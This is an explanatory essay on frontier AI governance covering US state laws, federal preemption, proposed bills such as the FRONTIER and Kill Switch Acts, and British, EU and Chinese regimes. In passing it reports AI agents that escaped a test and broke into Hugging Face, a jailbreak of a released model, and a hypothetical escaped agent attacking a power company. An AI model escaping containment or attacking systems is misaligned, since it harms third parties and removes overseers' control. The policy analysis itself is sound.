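Developers chose to pause their training in 2026, but the law already required some of their other safety work. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can, and members have introduced bills that would do so and give the executive new powers over frontier models.

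### What a statute can do that an order cannot

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Biden used for his revoked reporting duty. Its heavier requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If Larkspur, the imagined developer, passed both thresholds with its Heron model, it would have to:

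- publish a framework that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on Heron when it releases the model
- tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days
- regularly send that office a summary of the risks from its own use of Heron.

These duties apply to every developer above the thresholds, whereas the September accord covers only the six companies that signed it.

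California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it could easily afford the fines. But a lawsuit is harder to ignore than a broken promise, because the state's lawyers can question engineers under oath.

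A legislature can also create a regulator and fund it. New York's law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's costs. CAISI, by contrast, has no statute of its own.

A statute can also give companies a fair hearing. Both states have to go to court to collect a fine, so a developer can put its case to a judge before it pays. By contrast, Anthropic had to take Fable offline before any judge had reviewed the export letter.

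A new governor cannot revoke a statute the way Trump revoked Biden's order, but legislators can weaken one. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, then cut them after Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes.

The state laws also have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally has to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

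### The order of December 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Five months later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out its main instructions:

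- the Attorney General must form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department must publish a list of state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy
- Commerce must withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. This is the "non-deployment" part of a $42 billion programme, which pays for things other than building networks.

Trump had to work through lawsuits and funding because he could not preempt the state laws, or override them with federal law, himself. The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. A federal agency's rule can also override a state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that rule. An executive order without such a statute cannot override a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order.

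The task force therefore needs to show that a state law violates some other federal law. It would struggle to find a federal statute that conflicts with SB 53, since Congress has passed none on frontier models. It could argue that California is burdening interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

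The First Amendment probably offers a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California would reply that the disclosures SB 53 requires are about product testing, much like those on a safety label.

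The funding condition is also open to challenge. In 1987 the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but Congress had written that condition into a statute. Congress attached no condition about AI laws to the broadband money in 2021. States could also point to the 99–1 vote, because in the steel case justices gave weight to Congress's earlier rejection of a power to seize factories.

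Supporters of the order worry about a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The America First Policy Institute backs the order and wants a federal standard that keeps child safety and transparency rules but excludes what it considers ideological mandates, such as Colorado's.

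The patchwork argument is much stronger for laws like Colorado's, which affected any business that used AI in decisions such as hiring. A shop with branches in ten states might have had to follow ten sets of rules. The frontier laws apply to a few very large companies and closely resemble each other. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

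### What the order has achieved

The administration's clearest success came in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it in 2025.

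The White House stopped a Utah bill on frontier models without going to court. The bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter did not stop the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, from beating a sitting senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

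Other efforts have produced less. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind courts. In August the Justice Department supported xAI in its lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

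The Justice Department has since merged the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). Challenges to state laws, the old group's sole job, may now get less attention because the new group mainly coordinates cases against people and governments that misuse AI.

No state is publicly known to have lost broadband money because of its AI laws. The threat may have discouraged some legislators, though there would be little public evidence of it. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite industry requests for a veto. The known federal court filings concern discrimination and fake images, not frontier safety. After a year, the order has mainly had an effect where state politicians already had doubts about AI laws or shared the president's party.

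### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress could do with one statute what the task force is attempting case by case. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined twice-yearly audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, notes that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law, protecting them from a president who wanted to close them.

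Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the proposed freeze on state laws.

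On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
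| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Larkspur's auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough for Heron's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verification organisation would need a government licence, which it could lose if it approved a model that turned out to be unsafe. The September accord has no comparable check on the quality of auditors.

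Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost a company $365 million, or 1.8 per cent of its revenue if it earns $20 billion a year.

The bill's reporting duty is also broader than California's, because a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would most likely have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, three days after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

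### Emergency powers with limits

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary could stop a developer from training the model, using it internally or releasing it. No existing statute clearly gives the executive that power over a domestic company.

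The secretary could first issue a provisional order, then replace it with a final order after making a formal written finding. The table compares this procedure with the letter that took Fable off the market.

| | June 2026 export letter | FRONTIER Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access it can restrict | Foreign countries and foreign persons | Anyone's, including the developer's own |
| Reasons | Secretary gave none | Secretary must state the basis and the conditions for lifting the order |
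| Time limit | None | 45 days at most if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable on a new finding |
| Hearing | None | Secretary must decide within 30 days of the developer's request, and must justify the order |
| Court review | Very narrow | Ordinary review of final orders; only constitutional claims against provisional ones |
| Notice to Congress | Not required | Within 3 days |

A developer would normally also get a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order took effect, unless the secretary decided there was no time. If officials had used this procedure for Fable, they would have had to describe the jailbreak and show Anthropic the evidence. The company would still have had to wait for a court to decide whether the order was arbitrary. The export ban lasted 18 days, and a provisional order can last 45, so the episode could have ended before a judge was able to rule.

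It is also unclear whether the jailbreak would have met the standard. The bill covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed out that other companies' models produced the same exploit. The government could have answered that the bill's exception for public information does not cover other AI models' output.

One clause would make this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could then ask a court to block an order made under another law, such as the Export Control Reform Act. The clause would remove much of the threat behind the informal approvals of summer 2026.

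But the clause depends on the reason for the restriction. An official who cited Chinese espionage instead of catastrophic risk could still send an export letter, and the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier because it distrusted the company. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter to Anthropic, so a judge would have to work out from other evidence why officials acted. The clause would help most when officials had stated their reasons, and some might respond by saying less about them.

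Two other provisions could weaken the bill. It lets officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous. The bill would also not cover a specialised biological model like ESM3.

The bill's other weakness is the regulator's funding. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, license the verification organisations and read the incident reports. But registration fees may cover only the cost of registration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill on this point. If Congress did not provide enough money, the new office could be as short of staff as CAISI.

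### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on the same day. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

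The bill applies to systems whose training compute costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To compare that with the FRONTIER Act's threshold, suppose an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

The two thresholds are therefore fairly close at that price. But as computing gets cheaper, a model of any given size could eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the Kill Switch Act.

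The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this condition would exclude a new model such as Fable, which had been on sale for three days when the government wanted it withdrawn. The bill might reach such a model if officials treated successive versions as one system.

Sponsors introduced the bill soon after the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems the developer does not offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would deal with this case better because it covers internal use.

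### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

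Democrats cannot pass a frontier AI law alone with these majorities. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 senators and up to 290 House members to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

All the bills will also expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but no committee is reported to have approved it. Lieu's bill is in the Homeland Security Committee, and he wants to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him on 18 November to chair their caucus from January.

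Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The revised version, which she summarized on 19 November, would preempt only weaker state laws, an arrangement called floor preemption. Lau and colleagues add that she wants the act to cover AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

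A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, but it would give companies less of what they want from a federal law. If California required reports within 24 hours and Congress required them within 72, developers would still have to meet California's deadline. The change may therefore win Democratic votes but lose Republican votes that the bill needs in the Senate.

Congress may move sooner on chips. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress would thereby take back some of the discretion that let Trump approve H200 sales, and a later president could not regain it without Congress.

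States may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and picked up the attorney general's office in five states. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had already asked Congress to require safety tests and incident reports and to promise not to preempt state laws (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026).

### Why there is still no general frontier law

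Preemption has been the main obstacle to a federal AI law. Technology companies and the White House want such a law largely because it could replace state laws. Many Democrats and state officials of both parties fear that Congress would replace strong rules with weak ones. Each group can block a bill it dislikes, and the Great American AI Act faced this problem on its first day.

Members also disagree about the aim of federal AI legislation. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Committees also compete for authority over AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and the Kill Switch Act to a third. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special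 panel on AI, to protect their own authority.

There is also a serious case for waiting, because the technology changes so fast. A law written in early 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say to users, and might not have covered agents that break out of tests. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, lawmakers know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they understand it, people depend on it and it is hard to change.

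His dilemma supports both sides, because waiting also has drawbacks. The usual answer is to put lasting duties in the statute and let a regulator update the details. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours should still make sense in five years, even if a threshold based on training compute no longer does.

A related worry is that Congress rarely fixes old laws. A 1986 statute on electronic privacy still gives emails weaker protection once they are 180 days old, because storage was expensive at the time and legislators assumed that people would not keep old messages. A poor AI law could last as long, and if it preempted state laws, states could not correct its mistakes. Fiefia described a three-year freeze as "a lifetime in AI".

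Legislators can reduce this risk with an expiry date, as they did for the Defense Production Act, or with a federal floor. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill was not perfect but could pass this Congress, and called it a first step. The risk of a bad law is still a good reason to object to broad and permanent preemption, but it is a weaker reason to object to incident reports, which would give Congress the information it needs to write better rules later.

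Opponents of regulation also point to the burden on companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an argument from Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, that inconsistent rules cost small firms the most and could drive some services out of certain states. This concern applies less to the frontier bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would not have to produce a framework, undergo an audit or pay a fee. Even if it trained a model above the threshold, it would mainly have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents.

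Companies already face government demands without new legislation, such as the export letter to Anthropic and the White House's request that OpenAI limit a launch. This also weakens the argument from burden, which depends on companies facing few demands until Congress acts. A large developer might reasonably prefer a statute with audits and fines if it also limited what officials could do to it without a hearing.

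## Executives in Britain, the European Union and China, and agreements between governments

Britain, like the United States, has no national frontier AI law, even though its prime minister usually commands a majority in the House of Commons. A US president who wants such a law has to persuade a Congress that he may not control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers under a statute, and Chinese ministries write binding rules themselves.

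| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for action on frontier models | None specific to them | AI Act of 2024 | Ministry rules under general statutes |
| Must developers test before release? | No | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Yes, for public services that could sway opinion |
| Can the executive stop a release? | It has no specific power to | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU | Yes, by refusing a filing |

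### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside a government department. It cannot demand a model, inspect a developer or delay a release. Developers voluntarily let its researchers test their models. The researchers look for dangerous capabilities and for ways past the safeguards, then suggest fixes to the developer and report the risks to ministers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister for AI said that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026).

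In return, developers get help from AISI's testers, who can find flaws that the companies have missed. AISI is also much better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, though AISI will share that money with programmes to protect schools, hospitals and councils.

AISI's access to models has been uneven. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to have their models tested before release. The following year, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned about reports that AISI could not get access to some of them.

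*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, names three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. If AISI thought Larkspur's Heron model could help an amateur make a pathogen and Larkspur's staff disagreed, Larkspur would decide what to do. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

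AISI has more influence over ministers than over companies. It warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

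### Why ministers with a majority have not legislated

Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in 2024. The government drafted a bill on frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a law, says ministers also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The government has not brought in the binding rules or given AISI that footing.

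Part of the explanation is that ministers think most AI should be regulated where people use it. Under that approach, the medicines regulator would check an AI tool that reads X-rays. The approach works less well for an agent that escapes from a test, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for the developer. Ministers may also fear that strict rules would drive away investment and make developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. A majority helps only if ministers want to use it, because they control most of the parliamentary timetable and MPs who want a bill can rarely force one through.

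Pressure on the government to legislate grew in autumn 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Members of the House of Lords had already asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In November the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. The regulator it proposed could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. None of these recommendations binds the government.

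The business committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI, whereas ControlAI would turn AISI into the regulator. Companies may speak more openly to researchers who cannot punish them, which favours separation. A single body would avoid recruiting two teams from the small number of people who understand frontier models. The committee's plan seems safer while AISI depends on companies being open with it, provided that the regulator can use AISI's results.

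The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers one broad power to make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used this power. A minister might use it to disconnect a model running in a data centre in Wales, but it would not apply to a copy running in Texas.

For now the British government is relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not passed by the end of November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would also cover data centres. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats.

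Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A week before the government tabled the clause, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that ministers were offering no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack.

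Much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an act. Parliament can usually approve or reject these but not amend them, and the Commons last rejected one in 1979. A short clause in the Cyber Bill could therefore give a minister a great deal of power without a separate frontier AI law, though it could also have very little effect if ministers write narrow regulations.

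### The European Commission's powers

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and low enough to cover GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

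Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. If Larkspur sold Heron in Europe, a dispute might go like this:

1. The Commission asks Larkspur for documents about Heron's training and tests.
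2. If the documents do not settle the matter, it evaluates Heron itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can require access through Larkspur's programming interface or to the source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission asks Larkspur to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict Heron, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
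4. If Larkspur refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
5. Larkspur can take the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, 3 per cent is $600 million, far more than a first fine under New York's law. Larkspur would also get a hearing before any fine.

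Enforcement could be slow, though. Under a related law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. An official facing a dangerous release would probably negotiate with the developer first, using the threat of a fine.

The Commission's main step before August 2026 was to endorse a Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), developers who follow the Code write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. They define risk tiers by what the model can do, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach the higher tiers so that officials can prepare. The framework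 must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The Code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

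No fine or market restriction under these powers was publicly known by early December 2026, which is unsurprising after four months. It is therefore still unclear how the Commission will use an evaluation or how a court will judge a "serious and substantiated" concern.

### Filing and security assessment in China

Chinese ministries can regulate generative AI without new legislation because broad statutes on cybersecurity and data already give them authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued a milder final version with six other bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft. Companies can comment on a draft and lobby against it, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's rule.

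The rules, known as the Interim Measures, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider tests its service and submits the results to the CAC's local office, and the national office reviews the filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

The assessment mostly concerns the model's output. Zhang and colleagues list the criteria, which include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination, respecting individual rights and being reliable. A national standard adopted in April 2025 turns these into tests across 31 categories of risk. In technical guidance from 2024, for example, the provider puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it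 ought to refuse.

Those pass marks suit a regulator concerned about politically unacceptable answers, since one bad answer in twenty does limited harm. They would be too lenient for a test for biological weapons. A model that refused 95 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen would still help with 5 in every 100, so a determined user could get help by asking repeatedly.

The CAC enforces these rules. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included services that had skipped the filing. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and small programs inside larger apps, and had removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign shows that the CAC can act quickly on a large scale, but because most of the products were small applications, it offers little evidence of whether the CAC could judge a frontier model.

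Safety duties specific to frontier models are much weaker. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control but is not binding. Official guidelines on emergency response sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version the next year. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but has not published the results.

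The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the most detailed proposal in July 2025. Their framework sets "yellow lines", which call for extra protection, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. No ministry has made it compulsory. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require catastrophic-risk tests and make every frontier developer maintain a policy of this kind.

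The CAC could probably impose such a duty on services offered to the public with a new rule, so its frontier requirements are weak largely by choice. A rule on dangerous models kept inside a company would be a bigger change, because the Interim Measures exempt models not offered to the public.

### How the developers' home country limits the others

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed allied governments that their own powers could do little to guarantee their testers access. Lutnick's letter made no exception for foreign governments' testers, and Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one.

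By October, AISI had regained pre-release access to major US models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with developers and the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. British testers therefore need consent from both the US government and the developer, and a British statute could compel only the developer.

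The Commission would face the same problem in enforcing the AI Act. Suppose it ordered an evaluation of Heron, and the US Commerce Department then told Larkspur it needed a licence to give any foreigner access. Larkspur could break American law by handing Heron over, or risk a European fine by refusing. It would most likely obey the US government and withdraw from Europe while the governments negotiated. The Commission would have kept a risky model off the European market without learning whether the model was dangerous.

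Market size gives the EU more leverage than Britain. The EU produces about 18 per cent of the world's output and Britain about 3 per cent. If a developer earning $20 billion a year drew its revenue in the same proportions, it would lose $3.6 billion a year by leaving the EU and $600 million by leaving Britain. It would accept expensive audits to keep its EU revenue, but might consider giving up its British revenue. Even the EU cannot be sure that developers will comply. Meta withheld some of its models from European users in 2024, citing uncertainty about EU rules.

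China's main AI developers are based in the country, so its ministries can question their staff, inspect their offices and stop a service. The ministries have no comparable power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and American chip controls affect what Chinese developers can build. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many strong models, which British or European firms can download and run themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such models are hard to control after release. A Chinese ministry could stop future releases, but neither it nor the European Commission could recall copies already in use.

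### The Seoul commitments

Governments can try to reach foreign developers by working with other governments. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

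At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The companies did better than the governments. Four more joined, and in spring 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted published policies from 12 of the 20. The ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris declaration contained none, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In November 2026 the business committee still listed "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among the gaps in British safeguards.

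Nobody has authority to decide whether a company has kept the commitments it made in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and the dispute went no further. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its own pledge to pause. That decision fits poorly with what it promised in Seoul, but no government could hold the company to that promise.

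The commitments still influenced lawmakers, who copied the idea. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code of Practice all call for developers to write a framework with thresholds and planned safeguards. Zhang and colleagues see governments converging on this model. Some of this convergence might have happened without the Seoul summit, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before it. But the summit gave other companies a deadline, and legislators could then require what much of the industry had already agreed to do.

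### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. In its statement the next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

A channel of this kind is meant to prevent one government from wrongly blaming another for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a power company in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the Pentagon. If an American official could call within the hour, explain the accident and help stop the agent, China would have less reason to retaliate. Both governments would benefit, so each has some reason to keep the promise even without a court to enforce it.

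Officials may hesitate to make the call because it reveals what an American model can do and how its developer lost control of it, and the other side may not believe them. They also need to know about the incident first. Chinese regulations already require AI providers to report incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. The United States still had no general federal reporting duty for frontier developers in early December, so its officials might not learn of an incident until a company or a victim came forward.

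Communication channels also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the AI channel works, because a call that prevented a crisis would probably stay secret.

### Agreements without a legislature

The Seoul ministers and the two presidents could act without a vote. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can make a political promise to another government on his own authority. British ministers can do the same without consulting Parliament. The European Commission has less freedom, because the EU's top court ruled in 2016 that the Commission should not have signed even a non-binding understanding with Switzerland without the approval of the member states'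 governments.

This makes such agreements quick to reach, and they can last if both sides find them useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 through a short memorandum that the Senate never voted on, and presidents of both parties kept it.

Agreements between governments bind weakly because they don't change anyone's legal duties at home. If a US president promises China that American developers will report every escaped AI agent, the president still needs a statute that requires them to report. The next president can drop the promise without anyone's approval, and China has no court in which to enforce it.

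Burnham's plans will meet the same difficulty. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street, it would commit governments to human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of the technology for good. He has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The business committee is gathering evidence on a stronger option, a global convention on AI safety. A convention could bind the governments that ratified it, but the United States could join by treaty only if 67 senators agreed. A compact could be ready much sooner, but Britain would be asking other countries for independent checks that its own ministers have no legal power to require.
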